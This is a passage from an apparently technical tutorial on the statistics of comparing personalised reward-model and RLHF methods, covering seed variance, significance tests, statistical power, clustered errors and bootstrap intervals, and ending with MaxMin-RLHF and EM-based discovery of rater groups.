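Borrowing a standard deviation from another method is also risky. *PRIOR* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning to two differently prepared starting models. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. With so few runs, chance would produce a ratio that extreme about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

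### Reward models that differ only in their seed

The most relevant measurements come from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. One task used the Reddit TL;DR comparisons, the same dataset as the five-rater experiment, and another used comparisons of how helpful a chatbot's replies were. The table gives the average pairwise accuracy and its standard deviation.

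| Parameters | Reddit TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |

These figures include variation from different pretraining seeds. Personalisation experiments normally start every run from the same pretrained model, so their scores could vary less.

The standard deviation across seeds ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 points in the table, and this difference matters a lot when judging gains like the 1.4 points that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported with LLaMA3 8B. Two single runs of the *same* method will differ by at least 1.4 points about one time in five if the standard deviation is 0.8, but about one time in a thousand if it is 0.3. Nobody can tell which standard deviation applies without repeating the runs on that model and that data.

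The reward models are not interchangeable, even though their accuracy is similar. Eisenstein and colleagues had each one choose the best of 16 new responses to the same prompt. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Each also scored its own choices much higher than reward models from other pretraining seeds did. When the team trained policies on the Reddit task, the reward models agreed less as the policies' responses became less like those in the original comparisons.

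Repeating only the reward-model stage and checking pairwise accuracy will therefore understate how much the final chatbot can vary. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, repeated policy training 80 times in each of several settings. In one, they trained GPT-2 with the averaged scores of ten reward models and graded the results with a larger reward model. The grades averaged 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and 29% of the runs ended up worse than the starting model. All 80 runs used the same ten reward models, so training new ones each time could have widened the spread.

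(Banerjee and colleagues also show ten identically configured reward models giving very different scores to a single response. This is weaker evidence, because rewards have no natural zero.)

### What an error bar from one run leaves out

Researchers who train a model once can still attach an error bar to its score, usually by calculating how much the score would change with other test questions of the same kind. That error bar is right for someone who wants to use that trained model, but it doesn't include how much scores vary between seeds, which matters to anyone who wants to train their own model with the same method.

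In the Greek experiment, a test of that size implies an error bar of ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation from training at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding a seed effect with a standard deviation of 4.4 gives

$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 4.4^2} \approx 4.7,$$

or a margin of about ±9 for what one run says about the method. Even with 2.3, the low end of their interval for the seed effect, the margin would be nearly ±6.

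Adding test questions would shrink the 1.7 but not the seed's effect on the whole run. Adding seeds would reduce the seed effect but not the 1.7, because a hundred runs scored on the same 125 questions would give a very precise average for only those questions. Neither change would add raters. Park and colleagues' t-test compares repeated runs, so it tests whether the gap would survive retraining on the same five people's data, not whether five other people would show a gap.

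Because retraining takes a lot of compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved copies (checkpoints) of a single run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns against using this figure to decide how many seeds a comparison needs. The checkpoints all share one initialisation and nearly all of their training history. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only with the first seed, its last few checkpoints would probably not have indicated that another seed would score 7.5 points lower.

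### Choosing the best score

Developers usually train a method several times, with different learning rates, numbers of groups or lengths of training, and keep the version that scores best. That version tends to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates how good it is.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Suppose a team tries $K$ versions whose true scores have standard deviation $s$, and each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation $e$. If both are normally distributed, the best measured score exceeds that version's true score by an average of

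$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for 16. With an error of 0.5 points and 16 versions that are really all the same, the best one looks 0.9 points better than it is. If the true scores also vary by 0.5 points, the figure falls to 0.6. A team that tunes its own method this way and runs the pooled baseline once, with default settings, could report a gain of nearly a point from a method that does nothing.

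Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. When every choice was based on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Verma describes a similar problem with a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on a set of 500.

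The bias is sometimes smaller. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that their own automated machine-learning system had been using the test set to pick the best of several dozen candidate models. This inflated its accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of the inflation expected if the candidates' errors were independent. All the candidates faced the same test items, so an easy set of items raised every score and had little effect on which candidate scored highest. Even so, selecting on the test set raised the share of datasets on which their system beat its competitors by 4.8 percentage points.

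Testing models on the same items does not cancel luck in the seed. A new test set won't reveal it either, because a model from a lucky seed may really be better than models trained with the same settings and other seeds, and will keep scoring well. It would be a mistake to credit the settings for that. To measure what the settings contributed, a team has to choose them first, then retrain with new seeds and report every run. *MLToolBench* (2026) avoids part of the problem by scoring the final checkpoint from each of three seeds, without choosing a seed or checkpoint by its test result. Its baseline scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, and the paper reports the average, 47.9%.

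## Testing whether one method really beats another

After fixing its settings and retraining each method with new seeds, a team has two short lists of scores and must judge whether the gap between their averages is more than luck. Park and colleagues used a t-test on three scores per method. Their paper doesn't list the scores, so the calculations here use six made-up scores of about the right size.

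| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Personalised model | 74.7 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 74.6 |

### The t-test

The personalised model leads by 1.3 points. For both methods, the standard deviation $s$ of the three scores is 0.46 points. The standard error of the gap between two averages of $n$ runs is

$$s\sqrt{2/n} = 0.46 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.37,$$

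and $t$ is the gap divided by its standard error, or about 3.5.

Suppose the two methods are equally good on average, and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then $t$ will usually be close to zero, and statisticians know exactly how often it will stray by any given amount. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. (People often mistake it for the probability that the methods are equally good.)

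That probability depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the six runs minus the two averages, or 4. With hundreds of runs, a $t$ of 1.96 would give p = 0.05, the usual threshold. With 4 degrees of freedom, $t$ has to reach 2.78, because a standard deviation based on so few runs can easily be too small. The $t$ of 3.5 in the example gives p = 0.03.

Park and colleagues report p < 0.006 for two comparisons on LLaMA3 8B. With 4 degrees of freedom, that requires a $t$ of at least about 5.3, so each gap was at least 4.3 times the run-to-run standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for reward models on the same tasks. If the standard deviation here was in that range, the minimum gap would be between 1.3 and 3.5 points.

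If each run of one method shares a seed with a run of the other, a paired test can check whether the average difference within pairs is zero. In the example, the differences are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.2, which vary so little that $t$ rises to 13. But three differences leave only 2 degrees of freedom, so reaching p = 0.05 now takes a $t$ of 4.3, and a $t$ of 13 gives p = 0.006. Without pairing, the same six scores give p = 0.03.

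Pairing runs by seed is legitimate when a seed that gives one method a high score tends to give the other a high score too. With three pairs, the correlation between the two methods' scores has to be above roughly 0.5 to make up for the lost degrees of freedom. The team also has to decide whether to pair before seeing the scores. Park and colleagues don't say whether their test was paired, or what changed between the three repeats.

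A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it shows how large the gain might be. Without pairing, the 95% interval in the example is

$$1.3 \pm 2.78 \times 0.37,$$

or 0.3 to 2.3 points. The personalised model is probably better, but the gain could be trivial or larger than most published ones. A reader can partly reconstruct such an interval from a p-value. With 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.006 means that the interval runs from about half the observed gap to one and a half times it, whatever the gap was.

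### Unequal spread and occasional bad runs

The ordinary t-test assumes that both methods vary equally between runs. Welch's version drops this assumption. It uses $\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}$ as the standard error and calculates the degrees of freedom as

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}.$$

When both methods have the same number of runs, Welch's test gives the same $t$ as before and changes only the degrees of freedom. With three runs per method, the degrees of freedom lie between 2 and 4. Standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08, like those in *PRIOR*, give 2.1 degrees of freedom and raise the $t$ needed for p = 0.05 from 2.78 to about 4.1. Three runs are too few to show whether two methods' results vary equally, so Welch's test is the safer default.

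Both versions assume normally distributed scores. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this assumption fitted their five tasks well. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who had one run far below the other two, thought their results looked more like an occasional failure than symmetric scatter. If each run has a one-in-three chance of failing like that, about 30% of three-run experiments will contain no failure, and those experiments will show a tiny standard deviation and an average about 2.5 points too high.

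A permutation test avoids the normality assumption by comparing the observed result with all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two lists of three. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, as in the example, two of the 20 divisions are that extreme (the observed one and the same division with the methods swapped), so p can't be lower than 0.10. The lowest possible p is 0.008 with five runs per method and 0.002 with six. Any p-value below 0.006 from three runs per method therefore relies on the normality assumption.

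### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gain that really exists. Write $\Delta$ for the true gain and $\sigma$ for the run-to-run standard deviation. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When the gain equals one standard deviation, this comes to about 16 runs per method, and halving the gain quadruples the number. The formula uses the normal distribution in place of the t distribution, so it is a little optimistic when the answer is small.

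| True gain, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 0.8 | Runs per method, by the formula | Runs per method, by an exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 63 | 64 |

With three runs per method, a test has 80% power only if the true gain is at least about three standard deviations. Detecting the 1.4-point gain that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported on LLaMA3 8B with the same power would take six or seven runs per method if the standard deviation is 0.8 points.

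Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same formula with 90% power and their standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. These figures are also uncertain, because the number of runs needed for the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400 across their 95% interval for the standard deviation.

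More seeds also help only with variation that the seed controls. Bouthillier and colleagues retrained models 200 times for each source of variation and found that redrawing the data usually mattered more than twice as much, in variance, as redrawing the initial weights. Repeats that share their data and settings share whatever luck came with them. If the correlation between repeats is $\rho$, the variance of an average over $k$ of them is

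$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred repeats are worth about two independent ones.

This is close to what happened in their experiments. When they varied only the initial weights, the repeats were at best as informative as two complete repeats with fresh data and fresh tuning. When they varied everything except the tuning, the repeats were equivalent to between 2 and 100 complete ones, depending on the task. A hundred repeats without fresh tuning took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for a hundred complete ones. Some shared random variation cancels out when two methods use the same data, but a split that happens to favour one of them will favour it in every run.

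### Errors from the test comparisons

The t-test on runs does not account for the sampling error from using a finite set of test comparisons. For a model with accuracy $a$ on $m$ independent comparisons, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. At 65% accuracy on the 6,190 test comparisons in the five-rater experiment, this is 0.6 percentage points.

When two models are tested on separate sets of comparisons, the squared standard error of the gap between their accuracies is the sum of their squared standard errors. With accuracies of 73.3% and 74.6% on 6,190 comparisons each, the standard error of the gap is 0.8 points, so the 1.3-point lead is only 1.7 standard errors.

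Testing both models on the same comparisons does much better, because those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the two models differ on 619 of the 6,190. The personalised model alone is right on $b = 350$ of these, and the pooled model alone is right on $c = 269$. The gap is still 81 comparisons, or 1.3 points, but its standard error is now

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{m}} \approx 0.4 \text{ points},$$

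and the lead is 3.3 standard errors. This costs nothing except keeping a record of which comparisons each model got right.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. In general, pairing subtracts twice the covariance between the two models' scores from the variance of their difference. If the models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but that is an arithmetic slip. Correcting it lowers the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap in that example from 969 to about 727.)

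The follow-up by Shashidhar and colleagues shows how much data small gaps can need. Their better group model scored 1.1 points more than the pooled model's 52.1%. With independent test sets, the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,(0.52\times0.48 + 0.53\times0.47)}{0.011^2} \approx 16{,}000$$

comparisons per model. Even then, a true gap of 1.1 points would pass the threshold only half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to enlarge it. For 80% power, each model needs about 32,000. If both models faced the same comparisons and differed on 30% of them, about 19,000 would be enough, and if they differed on 10%, about 6,500.

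Shashidhar and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they used for testing. If they tested each group model only on its own group's choices, part of its lead over the pooled model could also arise because that group's raters are easier to predict. Scoring the pooled model separately on each group's comparisons would remove this problem and allow a paired test.

When a chatbot is being tested, randomness in its answers adds further noise. Miller suggests sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores before calculating the standard error. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because that can make scores vary more from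 question to question and changes the behaviour being tested.

### Five raters and everyone else

The standard error of 0.6 points treats the 6,190 comparisons as independent, but they came from only five people. Some people are easier to predict than others, so a model that predicts one of a rater's choices correctly is slightly more likely to predict that rater's other choices correctly.

Miller deals with a similar problem in reading tests, where many questions concern the same passage. The clustered standard error adds the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance:

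$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s),$$

where $s_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average. If scores in the same group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

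In preference data, the groups are raters. If each rater supplies $q$ comparisons and the correlation between any two results from the same rater is $\rho$, then $m$ comparisons are worth only $m/(1+(q-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 1,238 per rater and a correlation of just 0.01,

$$\frac{6{,}190}{1 + 1{,}237\times 0.01} \approx 463,$$

and the standard error at 65% accuracy rises from 0.6 to 2.2 points.

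At this accuracy, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the model's true accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which is quite plausible. An average over five such raters has a standard error of $4.8/\sqrt{5} = 2.1$ points before any other noise, and more comparisons from the same five people cannot lower that. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses the same issue in planning evaluations.

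This error matters for claims about other people, but not for claims about these five.

Pairing helps here as well, because a rater who is hard to predict lowers both models' scores. The standard error then depends on how much the *gain* varies from person to person. Suppose the personalised model's gains for the five raters are 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The average is 1.3 again, but the standard deviation is 1.2 and the standard error is $1.2/\sqrt5 = 0.54$. Five gains have 4 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval is $1.3 \pm 2.78\times0.54$, which includes zero.

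| What could have been different | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training seeds, with the same data | 0.37 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Test comparisons, from the same raters | 0.40 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| Which people were the raters | 0.54 | −0.2 to 2.8 |

Each interval covers one source of error, though the last also includes noise from each rater's finite set of comparisons. A claim meant to hold for new seeds and new comparisons has to account for both sources. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.37^2+0.40^2} \approx 0.55$.

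Even the third interval assumes that the raters are a random sample. The five in this experiment were the most active of a group of paid labellers, so they can't support a claim about people in general, however small the p-value. A test that doesn't assume normality couldn't support that claim either. Even if personalising helped all five raters, p would be 0.06, because all five results would go the same way 2 times in 32 if there were no real difference.

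### Several comparisons at once

With two language models and three alternatives to the pooled model, Park and colleagues could make six comparisons with the baseline. If none of the alternatives were better and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one test would give p < 0.05 would be $1-0.95^6$, or 26%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For six tests, the threshold falls to 0.0083, and both reported p-values pass. If the team had instead tested every pair of its four reward models on both language models, there would have been 12 tests and a threshold of 0.0042. A p-value known only to be below 0.006 might not pass.

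Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and is never stricter. It checks the smallest of six p-values against 0.05/6, the next against 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The number of tests has to include comparisons the team looked at but left out of the paper. Otherwise the team could avoid the correction by reporting fewer comparisons.

Both methods remain valid when the tests share data, as they do here, because the personalised and clustered models were each compared with the same pooled runs. If those runs did poorly by chance, both models would look better than they are, so the second significant result is weaker confirmation of the first than it appears.

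The problem is worse when researchers look for individuals who benefit. Among PRISM's 1,500 participants, separate tests at the 5% threshold would flag about 75 people even if personalising helped nobody. Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.00003 for each person, which is impossible to reach with a handful of test comparisons per person. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more practical here because it limits the expected share of false positives among the people flagged, rather than the chance of any false positive.

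### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. For an average over 20 runs, it draws 20 scores with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages them and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap is useful when there is no simple formula for a measure's uncertainty, as with accuracy for the worst-off tenth of users.

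For a comparison of two personalisation methods, a bootstrap over runs and users could work like this:

1. Draw as many users as there are in the data, with replacement.
2. Draw as many runs of each method as there are, with replacement.
3. Calculate the gap between the methods for those users and runs.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps.

All of a user's comparisons have to be drawn together, since drawing them separately would again treat them as independent. Steps 1 and 2 are separate draws because every run is scored on every user. The procedure is still an approximation, because replacing some of the users would also have changed the data used to train the shared representation.

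Bootstrap confidence intervals are unreliable with very few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) tested them by drawing small sets from 200 runs of a game-playing algorithm on 26 Atari games. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three, even though the method pooled scores from all the games.

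The bootstrap does worse on a single dataset with three runs. One resample in 27 (3.7%) repeats the lowest score three times, and another one in 27 repeats the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the "95%" interval for a method's average runs from its lowest score to its highest. That range misses the true median whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time. If scores are symmetric, the median equals the average, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With five raters, the figure is about 85%. A t interval is the better choice in both cases if the scores are roughly normal.

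### Claims of no difference

Personalising may have made a difference for GPT-J 6B even though no significant gap was reported, because a test with three runs per method will miss most gains smaller than two or three standard deviations.

To support a claim of no difference, a team can use an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, the largest gap it would consider unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap at the top of the margin and the other against a gap at the bottom. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% at its own end.)

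Suppose two methods differ by 0.2 points, the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.5, and the equivalence margin is 1 point in either direction. With three runs each, the 90% interval for the difference is −0.7 to 1.1, so the true gap could still exceed the margin. With ten runs each and the same observed gap, the interval is −0.2 to 0.6, which is within the margin and supports equivalence.

If the methods are truly equal, 80% power requires about

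$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{M^2}$$

runs per method, where $M$ is the margin. That is about 17 when the margin equals one standard deviation, slightly more than it takes to detect a gain of the same size. Someone who only wants to show that a cheaper method is not much worse can test one end of the margin and needs fewer runs.

A team has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how large a difference matters in use. Otherwise it can always choose a margin wide enough to support the conclusion it wants.

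### Do tests on a few runs help?

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because a threshold turns gradual evidence into a yes or no, readers take "not significant" to mean "no effect", and with enough data a trivial gap becomes significant. They prefer intervals and estimates of the size of the gain. Their own evidence is mainly against comparing averages without any measure of uncertainty. When they ran five algorithms 100 times each, DER appeared to be better than OTR, although OTR's published scores were higher. On a different set of games, several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating their predecessor.

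Bouthillier and colleagues keep the test but add a requirement about the size of the gain. They estimate the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B. A counts as an improvement only if the confidence interval for this probability lies above 50% and extends past 75%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 75% corresponds to a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations.

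The paper compared this rule with common practice in simulations. Comparing one run of each method, and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement, gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful gains. Averaging 50 runs but requiring the same gap missed about 90%. The paper's rule, also with 50 runs, gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful gains.

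Most reward-model experiments can't include fifty runs, and the rule is unreliable with three. If method A wins all three pairs, every bootstrap resample also contains three wins, so the interval is 100% to 100% and A passes. Even if the two methods were equally good, A would win all three pairs one time in eight.

Miller and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) disagree about how to measure uncertainty from test items, not from training runs. Miller bases error bars on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent scores are close to normally distributed, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that CLT and bootstrap intervals were both too narrow. With 100 questions, nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.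 Clustering the standard errors did not fix this.

The usual formula fails most obviously when a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, because it gives a standard error of zero. For the same result, Wilson's interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior distribution over possible accuracies and update it with the results. Their Bayesian method was the only one they tried that stayed accurate for small sets of clustered questions.

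The different formulas nearly agree with 6,190 comparisons. But personalisation papers often report accuracy for one person, and Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies to anyone with as few comparisons as the typical PRISM participant.

A 95% t interval excludes zero exactly when the matching t-test gives p < 0.05, so an interval from three runs has the same weaknesses as the test, though its width makes them easier to notice. If scores are roughly normal, a t-test on three runs keeps false positives to 5%, but its power is low. When the true gain is one standard deviation, the test detects it about one time in six. The observed gap must be at least 2.3 times the estimated standard deviation to reach significance, so significant gains will usually look larger than they are. A significant result from three runs is therefore reasonable evidence that a gain exists but poor evidence of its size,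 and a non-significant result provides very little evidence either way.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had too few runs to measure small differences in accuracy, so they looked for larger effects. Fine-tuning had raised the share of reasoning written in the user's language from zero to about 98% for Greek questions, which is much larger than any plausible variation between seeds. They kept only one accuracy effect, which had recurred across 15 separately trained models. Personalisation researchers could also look for larger effects by testing on prompts where people are known to disagree strongly, since a personal model should gain much more there than on a random sample.

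### A procedure for comparing two methods

1. Before training, write down the main comparison, the smallest gain that would matter and whom the claim is about. Decide whether runs will be paired by seed.
2. Run the baseline at least five times to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation, and put it into the formula for $n$. If the answer is unaffordable, look for a test on which the gain should be larger.
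3. Give both methods the same tuning effort, then retrain each with new seeds. Score every run on the same comparisons and save each result with its seed and rater.
4. Print every run's score. If one is far from the rest, find out why, but don't drop it.
5. Calculate Welch's 95% interval for the gap between run averages, or the paired interval if that was the plan.
6. For a claim about new comparisons from the same raters, add the paired error from the test items. For a claim about other people, average each rater's gain over the runs and calculate a t interval across raters. Recruit far more than five.
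7. Apply Holm's method to all the comparisons made, including unreported ones.
8. Claim "no difference" only if the 90% interval fits inside the margin chosen in advance.

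## Reward models for groups and protection of the worst-served group

Clustered reward models don't determine how to train one chatbot to serve every group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed finding the groups from people's choices and then training the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. Later researchers have tried to fix problems with both steps.

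### Why a pooled model favours the larger group

Suppose 80% of raters pick response A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 10% of the time. A pooled model learns the average, 74%, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 too high for the minority. With two groups, each group's error is the gap between their rates multiplied by the other group's share of the data.

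Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the reward a group loses. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the data, and let $\epsilon$ measure how far its preferences are from everyone else's. The pooled choice probabilities differ from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. Bradley–Terry probabilities change only gradually with the reward model's parameters, so the pooled parameters must also be some distance from the group's. The KL penalty gives each reward function a single best policy, so a policy trained on the pooled rewards must fall short of the group's own best policy. The theorem puts the shortfall at

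$$\text{gap}_u \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u).$$

$D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, $\lambda$ depends on how varied the features are, and $L$ is the reciprocal of the smallest probability the policy gives to any response.

The last step of the proof drops a square by mistake, so the argument supports only $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller but still positive. $L$ is a bigger problem because it depends on the probability of the least likely response. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 words can write about $10^{90}$ different 20-word responses, so the least likely one has a probability below $10^{-90}$, which makes the bound practically zero. A developer can't use it to predict how much a minority will lose.

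If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, whether it comes from pooled rewards or from MaxMin. The theorem's title, "An Impossibility Result", therefore fits MaxMin as well as pooled rewards. The case for MaxMin is instead that pooling puts most of the loss on the smaller group.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a similar result about prediction. If each of $K$ groups makes at least a share $\rho$ of the choices, a pooled model's average loss exceeds that of a model that knows each rater's group by at least $2\rho K$ times the variance of the groups' choice probabilities. For two equal groups that pick A 90% and 10% of the time, the bound is 0.32 and the true excess is 0.37. (The published theorem averages over pairs of responses before taking the variance. If both responses come independently from the same model, that average is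 50% for every group and the bound vanishes, so it is useful only for one pair at a time.)

Using several reward models does not by itself remove this excess. For a single anonymous comparison, the best prediction from a set of group models is their average, which equals the pooled prediction. Removing the excess requires information about which group the person belongs to, such as their other choices or the wording of the prompt.

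### Finding the groups from people's choices

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit a model when a variable is hidden. Here the hidden variable is each person's group, and EM alternates between estimating the groups and refitting the models. Chakraborty and colleagues use a simplified version with hard assignment, which puts each person wholly in one group, as Park and colleagues did with their five raters.

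Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the full version, in which a person can belong partly to several groups. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one DPO policy per group:

1. Calculate how likely person $i$ is to belong to group $k$, using the group's estimated share $\eta_k$ and the probability $P_k$ that its current model gives to each of the person's choices:

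$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}.$$

2. Set each group's share to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over people.
3. Train each group's policy on everyone's comparisons, giving person $i$'s comparisons the weight $\gamma_{ik}$.
4. Repeat.

Suppose group 1's model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 40%, and group 2's model gives them 50%, 40% and 60%. Multiplying these gives the three choices together a probability of 0.224 under group 1's model and 0.12 under group 2's. Hard assignment puts the rater in group 1, which has the higher probability. EM gives group 1 a weight of 65% if the groups are equally large, but only 32% if group 1 contains a fifth of the population. With so few choices, EM tends to shift people's weights towards the larger group.

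This effect shrinks with more data. If each choice is 1.2 times as probable under one model as under the other, 32 choices together are about 340 times as probable under the first, so hard and soft assignment nearly agree.

The policies must also start out different, because identical policies would give everybody the same weights and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by K-means, a simpler clustering method.

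### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Once each group has a reward model $r_u$, MaxMin looks for the policy

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The algorithm estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, takes a reinforcement learning step to raise the lowest one, and repeats the process. Using the minimum comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory and is one of a family of aggregation rules. The formula does not include group size, so a group of ten people with unusual tastes can count for as much as a group of ten thousand.

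Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on film reviews written by GPT-2. In their simulated data, an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. The policy trained on pooled rewards wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote positive, short ones.

Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open chatbot with seven billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the raters, following instructions such as choosing the response an elementary school student could easily understand or the one only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. EM with two reward models sorted every user correctly by the fourth round.

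To test the effect of imbalance, the team trained pooled models on mixes with more and more users from the "easy" group. GPT-4 then compared each final chatbot's answers to 50 prompts with the original Tulu2-7B's answers, judging by each group's stated preference. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the final chatbot won.

| Training data (easy : expert) | Reward accuracy, easy | Reward accuracy, expert | Win rate, easy | Win rate, expert |
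|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.00% | 51.97% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.78% | 44.00% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.81% | 48.00% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.11% | 45.08% |
| MaxMin | | | 57.50% | 60.00% |

At a 10:1 ratio, the pooled reward model predicts the expert group's choices less accurately than chance because it has learned the opposite preference. The chatbot's win rate with that group falls from 51.97% to 45.08%, compared with 60.00% for MaxMin.

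But MaxMin appears to have used the evenly mixed data, so it should be compared with the 1:1 row. About 8 of the 15 points between 60.00% and 45.08% are the difference between MaxMin and pooling on balanced data. The other 7 come from unbalancing the pooled data. The Tulu experiment therefore doesn't show how MaxMin performs when one group is small.

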